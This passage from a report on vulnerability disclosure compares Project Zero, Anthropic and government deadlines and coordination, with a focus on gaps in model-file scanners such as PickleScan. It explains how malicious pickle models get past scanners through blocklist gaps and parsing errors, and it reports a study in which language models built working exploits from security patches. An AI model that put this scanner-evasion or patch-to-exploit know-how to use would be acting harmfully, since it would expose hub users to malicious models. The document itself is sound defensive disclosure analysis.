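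That answer is less convincing now that Project Zero believes language models help attackers exploit flaws faster. It also never fit scanner gaps well. Project Zero acknowledged that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little extra work, such as errors in a program's logic. Someone who learns which function a scanner overlooks may need very little else to get a harmful model past it.

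Project Zero's past results also suggest that losing its grace period could matter. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3.1%, without a fix. If vendors had worked at the same speed with no grace period, it would have published 298, or 15.5%, without a fix. Some of those vendors might have worked faster if they had known they would get no extra time.

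Anthropic and Trail of Bits both set a fixed deadline and allow one short extension if the maintainer is close to a fix. This avoids much of the problem without making every date negotiable. It works only if the finder publishes when the extension ends, which Anthropic has not always done.

### Why Project Zero is phasing in the change

Before shortening its deadline, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to. They objected mainly that an immediate cut would expose users to attacks through unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also worried about distorted priorities and vendors giving up.

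Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, and the team chose a schedule it considered "challenging but realistic". The gradual change reduces the danger to users and the risk of vendors giving up, because vendors have more than a year to prepare for the 30-day limit. It does less to stop vendors from fixing flaws with deadlines before more serious ones. Project Zero had argued earlier that this problem would shrink if more researchers set deadlines, because vendors would then have to weigh all reports by overall impact. However, if the deadlines differ, a vendor may simply fix flaws in the order they fall due.

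The phase-in also helps some vendors more than others. A company can use the year to hire staff or automate its testing, but a volunteer who maintains a model scanner may have no more time in 2028 than in 2026. A 30-day limit would be demanding even for well-funded teams. Judging by Chrome's median fix times for 2026, more than half of its fixes for outside reports would have missed that limit, although most fixes for reports that credited an AI system would have met it.

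Anthropic is making the same reduction for high and critical flaws in a single step, with 46 days' notice. It will reach 30 days a year before Project Zero does. In return, it offers maintainers suggested patches and pacing agreements. Many of the maintainers it contacts are volunteers, who may find the sudden change harder to adapt to than large vendors would have if Project Zero had cut its deadline immediately.

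## What is published before and after a fix

The deadlines compared above mostly govern when technical details are published. Finders and maintainers can release other information about the same flaw earlier or later, and each kind of information helps different people.

| What comes out | What defenders can do with it | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a report exists | Ask about a fix and prepare to install it | Which program has an unfixed flaw |
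| Advisory | Check whether they are affected, then update or turn off a feature | The affected versions and usually the type of flaw |
| Technical details | Check the fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere | Where the flaw is and what triggers it |
| Working attack code | Test their own systems and judge the urgency | Much of what they need for an attack |
| Test files | Measure whether a scanner catches the problem | Ready-made examples to adapt |

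Project Zero (2019) publishes demonstration code partly because it helps administrators decide which patches to install first, and turning that code into an attack usually takes much more work. For a scanner gap, the demonstration is a model file that the scanner passes as safe, and an attacker may only need to replace its harmless command with a harmful one. Researchers therefore have more reason to hold back these files than demonstration code for a browser.

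### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. According to Willis (2025), the notice names the vendor or open-source project, the product, the report date and the deadline. It gives no technical details. A Google spokesperson said in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that the week is not a strict limit, because time zones and publication reviews can cause delays.

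The notices are meant for companies that build on other people's software. A supplier may have a fix ready long before these companies add it to their own products, a delay that Willis calls the upstream patch gap. Willis was writing mainly about chips and their drivers, but a hub's delay in installing a new version of PickleScan is a similar gap. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports privately with affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A public notice gives every company the same warning, but it is much vaguer than a private report.

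Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but warned that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic. Willis expected little alarm because people now accept that complex software has flaws. A severity rating would reassure users when a flaw is minor, but it would also show attackers which products to search first.

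Schneier's other objection was that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the listed flaws were in Google's own products. That was no longer true by 3 November 2026. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page then listed 44 open reports still within their deadline, of which 33 concerned Apple and three concerned Google. However, five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's Android and Pixel products.

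The same page offers little evidence that the notices shorten the upstream patch gap. It has a column for the date the first known user device received protection. Of the 57 closed reports on the 2026 list, 46 have "Unknown" in that column, and the other 11 have the date of the fix. Project Zero nevertheless kept the notices in its November 2026 policy.

No model scanner or loader appears on the list. Project Zero argues that attackers gain nothing useful from hearing that a component such as Android's media server has a flaw. Attackers would learn more from a notice about PickleScan, because the program is small and does one job, so the flaw would probably be that it passes some kind of harmful file as safe. But people already know that such gaps exist, and the notice would let a hub ask the maintainers when to expect a fix, which seems worth the small risk. Individual users would gain less,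 since they still would not know which files to distrust.

After Anthropic reports a flaw, its dashboard shows the severity and discovery date, but does not name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes. Outsiders can therefore count the serious flaws awaiting a fix, but a hub cannot tell whether any of them are in software it uses.

### Keeping details private after a fix

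Silvanovich argues that Project Zero's old 30-day delay no longer protects users, because attackers can compare a program's old and new versions to work out what the patch fixes. Language models have made this so fast that Silvanovich considers zero days a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time from patch to attack. The delay could also do harm by creating "a false sense of secrecy".

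Anthropic waits 30 days before publishing details so that users have time to install the fix. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop ongoing attacks. It may wait longer if the fix is unusually hard to install or the software is very widely used.

Delaying the full details may hold back attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, but it does little to stop those who can. It also leaves defenders without information they use to test fixes and choose temporary protections, according to Project Zero, which points out that defenders rarely have the resources to study a patch as closely as attackers do.

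The argument for Project Zero's new rule only partly supports it, because a vendor that fixes a flaw early now gets a longer delay than before until details are published. If attackers can understand the patch almost immediately, the extra days do little for users. The rule's simplicity is a better justification.

### How quickly a patch can become an attack

The best 2026 measurement comes from Anthropic researchers and mostly supports Project Zero. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave language models recent security patches and asked them to attack the unpatched versions. For Firefox, the models received the source code changes, the severity rating, and working copies of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. For Windows, they had no source code and worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public advisories.

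The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first flaw | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working attacks | 8 | 8 |

The first working Firefox attack took just under an hour. Mozilla publishes its source code, so an attacker could have started 18 days before users received the fix. The median wait for the patches in the study was 19 days. The Windows attacks, which gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, cost about $2,000 each in model use. In an older analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite for comparison, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

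These were laboratory attacks. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. Real attackers also have to find targets, avoid detection and recognise security patches among many ordinary code changes, whereas the researchers had already picked out the patches. Even with these advantages, the model failed to produce a working attack for ten of the 18 Firefox patches, so an estimate of zero days was too pessimistic for many flaws in June 2026. It is probably less pessimistic for newer models.

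Xiao and colleagues did not compare a model given only the patch with one also given a full technical account, which would show how much protection a 30-day delay still gives. The figures on real attacks that Joos reported do not measure this either, because they count from disclosure rather than from the release of the fix.

Thirty days also roughly matches the time users need to install a patch. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11, so these devices need less than 30 days. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait much longer for scheduled maintenance, so 30 days may be too short for them.

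### When the fix itself describes the gap

An attacker can easily find a gap in PickleScan's blocklist by reading the change that fixes it, because the newly added name is the one that was missing. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if the developers do not label it as a security fix. JFrog published its account of the three PickleScan gaps 91 days after the maintainers released the fix, but the delay concealed little from anyone who had studied the code change.

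For a missing name, the important interval therefore runs from when the code change becomes public until hubs install the new version. Maintainers can shorten it by preparing the change in a private copy of the code and publishing the new version and the advisory on the same day. They can also tell the hubs that run the scanner a few days earlier, under an embargo. Project Zero's concern about leaks applies here too, but a scanner's maintainers may need to tell only a few organisations, each of which can protect many users.

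Developers often publish a test with a fix to make sure the same mistake does not return, but the test can show how to trigger the flaw. Xiao and colleagues removed Mozilla's tests for this reason before giving the patches to the models. For a scanner, the natural test is a file that the old version passed as safe. Maintainers can keep that file private until the main hubs have updated, even though the code change is already public.

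Once the fix is out, there is little reason to delay explaining a missing name. A change to how a scanner reads archives is harder to interpret, so a short delay might still slow some attackers, though the Firefox results suggest it would not stop a capable one for long.

When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details and treats the problem as an ordinary bug. The team says this policy gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully. In the TorchServe dispute, however, immediate publication would have left scanner maintainers no time to cover the loading path.

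### How researchers release scanner test files

The two academic studies of scanner gaps described earlier handled their findings differently. Liu and colleagues write that they told all affected vendors before publication. Protect AI accepted some of the reports, updated its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. NVIDIA, the Keras team and PickleScan also acknowledged reports. However, the researchers did not wait for every response or fix before publishing, and more than 40 further reports to Protect AI's bounty programme were still awaiting review when they wrote the paper.

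Liu and colleagues restricted access to their malicious model files to authorised online scanning services and planned a controlled release of their database of gadgets. These limits make it harder to copy a finished attack, but the paper names some of the gadgets. It is also unclear how strictly access to the files has been controlled, because Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 of them and describe the collection as publicly available.

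Pradhan and colleagues write that they "would" disclose their attacks and proposed defences to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits. They give no dates and report no replies, so the paper does not establish that they told the vendors before publishing it. The list also omits the maintainers of PickleScan and ModelScan, the two tools that caught none of the harmful files, although these maintainers had the most to gain from an early warning.

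The ShadowPickle benchmark is also less open than its description as "publicly available" suggests. The researchers withhold the finished malicious models for security reasons but provide the scripts that create them and a list of harmless models to modify. Scanner developers can therefore repeat the tests and also create new ones, which a fixed collection would not allow. An attacker with the scripts can also create malicious models, so withholding the finished files gives limited protection.

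A safer order would be to send the files and scripts to the maintainers of every affected scanner first, publish the method and overall results next, and release the scripts after the maintainers have had time to update their scanners. Independent researchers would have to wait longer to check the work, but they could get access on request in the meantime, as Liu and colleagues planned for their gadget database.

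### Conference dates

Academic researchers also have to meet conference dates, which don't depend on how long a fix takes. A researcher who misses one may wait months for the next and risk another group publishing first. Company researchers are also tempted to save a finding for a well-attended talk, even if an earlier warning could help users.

Peer review can also increase the number of people who know about a flaw. Pradhan and colleagues prepared 160 models for reviewers, 120 of them malicious. Reviewers need such material to check the results, but a researcher under an embargo should tell the maintainers that other people will see it.

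Peer review usually takes months, so researchers who notify vendors before submitting a paper can often allow a full disclosure window and still present on time. Posting the paper online at submission removes much of that benefit. Even a full window is sometimes too short. NVIDIA, for example, postponed its decision on one of the NeMo loading paths for a year. If a fix isn't ready, researchers can still present the general weakness and their measurements on the planned date, and leave out the function names and files that would expose users of unfixed tools.

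## Weaknesses shared by many tools, and attacks already under way

Choosing a publication date is harder when several tools have the same weakness. The first maintainer to release a fix protects their own users but also shows attackers what to try on the other tools.

### Why one report may need many recipients

Scanner developers borrow from one another. SourcePulse's *modelscan by protectai* describes ModelScan as inspired by PickleScan. Purser, a newer tool, takes techniques from both, according to its page (*Purser*) on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. A mistake in PickleScan's method can therefore reappear in a tool whose developers never hear about the original mistake.

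Other organisations run the same scanner, as Hugging Face does with PickleScan, and a company can build it into its internal system for approving models.

A 2026 case from outside model tooling shows that one flaw can affect many products. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) describes a weakness in software that many websites use to open uploaded images. Researchers at the security company Hacktron found it on 25 July, and a patch followed within days. When they published their report on 17 September, they warned that any service without the latest patches could still be vulnerable. The products they listed included Meta's main services, GitHub's enterprise servers and the forum software Discourse.

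The recipients of a shared report need different amounts of notice. ModelScan's developers would have to find the mistake in their own code and write a fix, so they need to hear early. A hub that runs PickleScan mostly has to install the new version, so a few days may be enough.

### The 2025 parsing flaw

In 2025 a researcher known as Lyutoon found a mistake in how PickleScan read pickle instructions (credited in VulnCheck's *picklescan*). A specially made file could cause an unexpected error that made the scanner miss the file's harmful content. The flaw also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online pickle scanners, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025).

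| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August 2025 | PickleScan's maintainers release version 0.0.27, which fixes the flaw |
| 12 August 2025 | GitLab's database lists the advisory |
| 27 August 2025 | A GitHub user publicly proposes better detection for ModelScan |
| 23 May 2026 | The ModelScan proposal is still open |
| 17 June 2026 | VulnCheck issues a CVE for the flaw in PickleScan |

The release date comes from Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*. PickleScan's maintainers must have known about the flaw before then, but these records give no date for the private report, so nobody can calculate the disclosure window from them. The records also don't show whether anyone privately told ModelScan's developers or Hugging Face. If nobody did, they learned of the flaw from the advisory, at the same time as any attackers.

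*Fix Pickle Vulnerability Detection Gap* (ready-research, 2025), the August proposal for ModelScan, changes how the tool reads pickle instructions and recovers from errors, and extends its blocklist. In ready-research's own test, ModelScan caught 22 of 60 malicious files before the change and all 60 after it. The proposal was still open nine months later, with no visible reply from the developers. They may have fixed the parsing flaw another way, so ModelScan did not necessarily remain vulnerable. However, anyone who read the proposal could also learn which functions ModelScan was missing, a risk that a private report would have avoided.

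There appears to be no public record of when Hugging Face corrected its online scanners.

The advisory's text mentions ModelScan, but GitLab's database files it under PickleScan and lists only PickleScan versions. Programs that check a company's software against such databases usually match package names and version numbers, so a company that used only ModelScan would probably have received no automatic warning. The CVE did not help these users either, because OSV's *CVE-2025-71325* (2026) covers only PickleScan, and it appeared ten months after the fix.

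FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) describes a similar delay with OpenSSL, the encryption library. OpenSSL's developers corrected a mistake in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Suppliers who had installed the whole June release were protected eleven months before those who installed only the fixes that had a CVE. Hubs should likewise install new scanner versions without waiting for a CVE.

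### Finding everyone affected

A finder usually cannot identify everyone who uses an open-source component. FIRST recommends that the finder contact a coordinator, or that the first vendor to receive the report pass it on. Vendors can help by recording which outside components their products contain.

Scanner gaps are easier to trace than most shared flaws because the finder can run one harmless test file through several scanners and see which miss it. Most of the scanner errors Liu and colleagues found were common to all the scanners they tested, so a researcher who finds such an error in one scanner should assume that others have it until a test shows otherwise. Testing will not reveal private systems that contain a copy of an affected scanner, so the owners of those systems will have to rely on the public advisory.

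Finding the right contact can also take time. For example, Protect AI's *ModelScan* page announces that Palo Alto Networks has bought the company, so an old security address may no longer reach the right team. If several coordinators become involved, FIRST advises them to choose one as the lead. Everyone in a case can talk in one place on CERT/CC's VINCE platform.

Nobody took these steps in a 2015 case that FIRST describes. In January, a conference paper explained how attackers could run code through Apache Commons Collections, a widely used Java library, but nobody told the Apache project. In November, someone else drew on that paper to publish working attacks on several products, again without directly notifying the vendors or projects.

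Competition can also interfere with disclosure. FIRST lists commercial advantage among the reasons a vendor might keep information from its peers, and several companies that find gaps in free scanners sell scanners of their own. A company that learns of a shared flaw under embargo could fix its own product early and then advertise it as safer than its competitors' products. The parties should agree beforehand not to do this.

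### Agreeing on one date and one advisory

Linux distributors have long dealt with this problem because they all ship the same core software. They coordinate through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules, which limit an embargo to 14 days and recommend less than seven. Anyone reporting a flaw must propose a publication date. Members may share the details only with colleagues who need them to prepare the fix, and they may not send the fix to customers early. A member who leaks information must tell the list at once and investigate.

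Fourteen days is shorter than the deadlines described earlier, but the list expects reporters to contact the software's developers first. A fix should normally exist by the time the distributors hear of a flaw, so they only have to package and test it.

The same order would suit a gap that several scanners share. The finder would report it to the maintainers of PickleScan and ModelScan together, give them time to write fixes, and tell hubs a few days before publication. There seems to be no equivalent of the linux-distros mailing list for model scanners and hubs, although a small list would cover many users.

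One party may not be ready by the agreed date. FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product, which is a reason to wait. But waiting leaves everyone else's users unprotected, perhaps for months. A short extension makes sense if the late party is testing a fix. If it has not replied or cannot say when it will finish, the others should publish and name the unfixed tool in their advisory so that its users can stop relying on it.

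The parties can settle much of this in a shared draft advisory. On GitHub, a maintainer can invite outsiders to a private draft, where each party can add its affected and fixed versions. For the parsing flaw, a shared draft would have let ModelScan's developers enter their own version numbers. FIRST recommends using the same CVE wherever the same unmodified code appears, so that customers can tell whether a fix covers their product.

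Users may also benefit from advance notice. On 28 April 2016, OpenSSL's developers announced that they would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May, which gave companies five days to arrange staff and testing. FIRST suggests leaving the type of flaw out of such notices. A notice about a scanner can at least omit which files the scanner misses.

### How the Dirty Frag embargo broke

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One was in code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other in code for RxRPC, which a networked file system uses. Together they let someone with an ordinary account take full control of most Linux systems. Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, planned to publish on 12 May 2026, but the embargo failed on the day it began.

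| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws to the kernel's maintainers and sends patches to a developers' mailing list |
| 5 May | The IPsec fix enters the kernel's public code |
| 7 May | Kim tells linux-distros, an outsider publishes an attack on one of the flaws, and Kim then publishes everything |
| 8 May | Updated kernels contain the IPsec fix, but no released kernel fixes the RxRPC flaw |
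| 11 May | Microsoft reports limited attacks that may use Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, a similar flaw |
| 13 May | Kim's analysis shows that the IPsec fix accidentally exposed another flaw |
| 21 May | Developers have merged a patch for the other published variants |

Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) attributes the broken embargo to a leak by a third party. SiCk, who wrote one of the public attacks, disputes this in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), saying the attack came from reading the public IPsec fix after another researcher had publicly pointed out its resemblance to Copy Fail. SiCk reports having had no contact with anyone under the embargo and not knowing the planned date. This account covers only SiCk's own code, so it does not rule out a leak elsewhere, but it shows that an attack could appear within two days of the fix without a leak.

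The Linux procedure made this likely. Under the list's rules, Kim had to tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix before informing the distributors. According to *Documentation*, a 2023 proposal to update the kernel's instructions for reporting flaws, any kernel embargo runs from when a fix is available, whereas the list counts from the first message it receives. The IPsec fix had already been public for two days when the distributors' five days began.

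Under Openwall's rules, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in public code. The rules allow exceptions for recent kernel flaws, especially when the fix does not look like a security change. This fix did look like one, at least to an expert, so the embargo depended on nobody recognising it in the public code.

According to a timeline that a reader copied into the online discussion *Dirtyfrag*, the parties had agreed that Kim would publish the Dirty Frag attack if a third party published first. The agreement avoided an argument on the day, but it also made a combined attack public while the RxRPC flaw had no released fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) confirmed on 8 May that only the IPsec flaw had one. Administrators could block the affected parts of the kernel, but this risked breaking programs that needed them.

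The list's rules would have let Kim publish a description that day and hold back the attack code for up to 30 days. That would have been safer for the RxRPC flaw, although SiCk's speed suggests it might have gained only a few days.

According to the analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted on Kim's behalf, the rushed kernel fix of 5 May accidentally activated a path to another serious flaw, known as Fragnesia. The patch Solar Designer discussed on 21 May addressed the other published variants but not Fragnesia.

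Scanner maintainers could easily repeat the timing mistake. If PickleScan's maintainers publish a fix in their public code while ModelScan's developers are still working on theirs, an embargo on the advisory protects very little. All maintainers should keep their code changes private until the common date. They should also agree who will publish if the news gets out early, and prepare a warning that tells users what to do without a fix. If the weakness is a gap in a scanner, hubs could also temporarily mark the affected file type as unchecked.

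### What a hub has to do after a scanner fix

After installing a fixed scanner, a hub still has to rescan the files that passed the old one, which can be a lot of work. PickleScan's maintainers released nine more versions in the five months after they fixed the parsing flaw, according to Snyk's list. Skipping updates is also risky, since Snyk counts 12 known high-severity flaws in version 0.0.30, which came out 16 days after that fix.

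The hub can reduce the work by rescanning only files in formats the fix affects, starting with the most downloaded models. It could also show the scanner version and scan date next to each result, so users can see whether the result predates the fix.

If a rescan finds a harmful file, the hub should block further downloads and warn people who already have it. It can email users who were logged in when they downloaded it. Others may have downloaded it anonymously or received it from a colleague, so the hub also needs a public notice that stays online after the model is removed. The notice should include the file's hash so people can check whether they have the same file under another name.

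Hugging Face does not appear to publish which PickleScan version it uses, how soon it installs fixes, whether it then rescans every stored pickle file, or whether it contacts people who downloaded a file later found to be harmful. It may do this privately. Unless it confirms that it rescans files, users should not assume that an old "safe" result reflects the current scanner, and researchers who report a scanner gap should ask Hugging Face about rescanning.

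### Harmful models and packages already online

When a harmful model is already on a hub, its uploader knows what it does, so secrecy mainly keeps victims from finding out. The finder should tell the hub immediately. The hub can act without waiting for a fix, so it should aim to remove the file within hours and publish a warning soon afterwards. A disclosure window of 30 or 90 days would only let the file reach more people.

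Hugging Face quickly removed the two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported in January 2025, but the models also revealed a weakness in its scanner. The models and the weakness need separate handling. The hub can immediately name the models and warn people who downloaded them, while the finder keeps the details of how they passed the scanner private until the scanner's maintainers have had time to respond. That delay should be short, because at least one attacker already knows the method and anyone who kept a copy of the models can study it.

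Promptfoo, which develops a competing scanner, later said it had found four malicious models on Hugging Face that passed every scanner the hub used. It also said it had filed seven advisories about Fickling and PickleScan and that the maintainers had fixed all the flaws. Those fixes would not by themselves take the four models offline, which only Hugging Face could do.

A malicious software package calls for a similar response, but it can spread further before anyone notices. Other packages may install it automatically, so victims may never have heard of it, and company servers can keep copies after the public index deletes the original. Because code in the package can run during installation, anyone who installed it should remove it and replace the passwords and access keys stored on that computer. If the attacker took over a legitimate project, its maintainers have to regain control of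 their accounts before they release a clean version, or the attacker can upload another malicious one.

Attackers may instead be using a flaw in a legitimate tool that still has no fix. The tool can't be removed because people need it, but keeping the flaw private for long no longer makes sense either. Project Zero and Anthropic shorten their deadlines to seven days in such cases. Even seven days can be too long. CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May 2026, two days after attack code became public. If a workaround exists, the maintainer should announce it at once and keep the technical details private while finishing the fix.

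## Reporting to governments

A company whose software is under attack may have to tell a government as well as its users. In the United States, finders and software companies can ask the government for help with a flaw but generally do not have to report it. The European Union requires companies to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using. China requires them to report any flaw they learn of, even if no one has exploited it.

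| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and CERT/CC | Anyone | Any flaw they want help with | None |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Companies and others who choose to take part | Flaws found with AI | None |
| European Union | Manufacturers and some open-source foundations | Flaws under attack | First notice within 24 hours |
| China | Companies that provide products in China | Any flaw in their products | Two days |

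### CISA's five steps

CISA divides its disclosure process into collection, analysis, work on a remedy, time for users to apply it, and publication. It collects reports from researchers and vendors and also looks for flaws in public sources and through its own analysis. Idaho National Laboratory helps CISA with these cases. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) explains that the laboratory's analysts check existing CVEs and old cases to make sure a flaw is new before they open a case and put the researcher in touch with the vendor.

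CISA and the vendor then assess the risk, and the vendor prepares a patch or another remedy. Affected users are supposed to have time to apply it before CISA publishes a CVE record and an advisory. This early access works better for industrial equipment, whose makers usually know their customers, than for open-source tools such as PickleScan. CISA could still give the main model hubs a few days' notice.

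The parties communicate through VINCE, a platform sponsored by CISA and run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, and researchers can use an account under an invented name to take part in the discussion and answer the maintainer's questions.

If a vendor does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, even without a patch. CERT/CC's normal deadline for every case is also 45 days, counted from the first report. It publishes sooner for flaws under attack and later for those that require a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

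CERT/CC considers a 45-day deadline already difficult for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no prospect of publication may publish on their own to pressure the vendor.

These deadlines bind only the coordinators, so a finder with a 30-day deadline, such as Anthropic from January 2027, may publish before either coordinator does. In that case, the coordinator mainly helps by finding someone who can fix the flaw in time.

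CERT/CC can also decline a case. It considers how serious and widespread the flaw is and whether its involvement would help. It might decline a report about one name missing from PickleScan's blocklist if the maintainers are already responding. It would be much more likely to accept a parsing error shared by several scanners.

### Reports that stay out of the secrecy process

US agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it for spying or criminal investigations. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. CISA takes part in that process, but section 5.4 of the process's charter exempts flaws reported to CISA's disclosure programme, so reporting a flaw there does not prompt the agencies to consider keeping it secret under the process.

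The exemption cannot prevent an agency that found the same flaw independently from exploiting it before users install a fix. Before publication, CERT/CC also tells some outsiders about flaws, including experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk. This may help protect important systems, but it means more people could leak the information.

### When CISA lists an exploited flaw

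In June 2026, CISA opened a public form for researchers and vendors to nominate entries to its catalogue of exploited flaws, according to *Policy Pulse*. Once a flaw is listed, civilian federal agencies have a deadline to repair it, which can be as short as three days for the most critical flaws.

This legal duty falls on agencies that use the software, not on the person who found the flaw or the volunteer who maintains the code. If federal agencies use a model-serving program, a nomination may do more than another blog post to get a finished patch installed. A nomination does not help with a flaw that has neither a patch nor a workaround.

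### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle is a newer voluntary channel for the large number of flaws that people now find with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with help from the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches.

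The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after that deadline. Gold Eagle was already receiving reports by then. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would sort the confirmed flaws and work on fixes.

CISA gave a narrower description in August. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle screens incoming reports, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE. The Software Engineering Institute gave Cybersecurity Dive a slightly different order: VINCE itself takes in the reports, and software analyses and ranks them before they reach CERT/CC. In both accounts, reports go through automated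 screening before they reach human coordinators.

Gold Eagle does not replace direct reports to maintainers. CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for ordinary disclosures, and companies that have been attacked must still report incidents through existing channels, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. It can recommend that a vendor fix one flaw before another, but the executive order gives it no new power to compel a repair. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* describes its role as coordination.

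The order also sets no date for publication. *Policy Pulse* criticised it in June for creating a way to find and sort flaws without specifying how they would reach defenders. According to CISA's August account, a report that becomes a VINCE case falls under CISA's existing disclosure rules, which partly addresses this criticism. If a report does not become a case, the finder still needs to check whether anyone has told the maintainer.

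If a company uses AI to find 50 names missing from PickleScan's blocklist, the simplest course is still one private report to the maintainers. Gold Eagle could help if several companies were running the same search and could agree to combine their results, or if the maintainers did not reply. Sending all 50 names to Gold Eagle first would add a step before the people who can change the blocklist hear about them.

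### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Katie Moussouris, who explained Microsoft's move to "coordinated" disclosure in 2010 and now runs a consultancy, thinks a clearinghouse would help maintainers if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that it can prevent duplicate searches only among its own participants. Other researchers will keep examining the same code and writing directly to maintainers.

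Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The institute's answer is automation, which may work for duplicates and obviously wrong reports, but the experience of Anthropic's reviewers suggests that human checking remains slow even when most findings are real. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle would rely on the government's existing resources.

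Lower staffing and funding have already affected other parts of the government's vulnerability work, according to Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share information about attacks. He told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST was adding details to only some of the entries in its vulnerability database (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). *Policy Pulse* cites an inspector general's finding that NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. The disagreement over PickleScan's scores is therefore not unusual, and a government channel is unlikely to settle it.

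Critics also question who is in charge. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which secures AI-written code, argues that Congress gave this work to CISA and that the government should restore CISA's staff instead of giving the Treasury a new role. The Treasury is connected through the banks, which were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model. CISA answers that it helps run the clearinghouse and that Gold Eagle adds to private efforts without replacing them.

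Three other efforts began within about a month of Gold Eagle. Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates disclosure; Athena, from the software security company Chainguard, organises findings; and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. A maintainer could receive a report of the same flaw from each of them, the kind of duplication Gold Eagle is supposed to reduce. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes the organisers will agree on whom to tell and in what order.

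Lorenc expects few people to report to Gold Eagle first but thinks the government has an important role in telling users about a flaw and what they can do about it. That role seems the strongest case for Gold Eagle, because a hub operator or hospital may ignore a notice from a small scanner project but act on the same notice from CISA. Moussouris cautions that a central body cannot set one order for repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

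The government has released few details of how Gold Eagle works, so its supporters and critics have little evidence to judge it by. Moussouris advises Gold Eagle to record how quickly participants currently fix flaws, so that it can later show whether anything improved. For model tooling, a useful measure would be the time from a report until the main hubs run a corrected scanner, not the number of reports received.

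### The law that protects companies that share

Companies may hesitate to tell the government about an unfixed flaw. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerability reports to Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* and wants clearer legal protection for companies that report voluntarily.

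The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of cyber threats with the government or each other. On the day the Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched, a senior official said it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law lapse.

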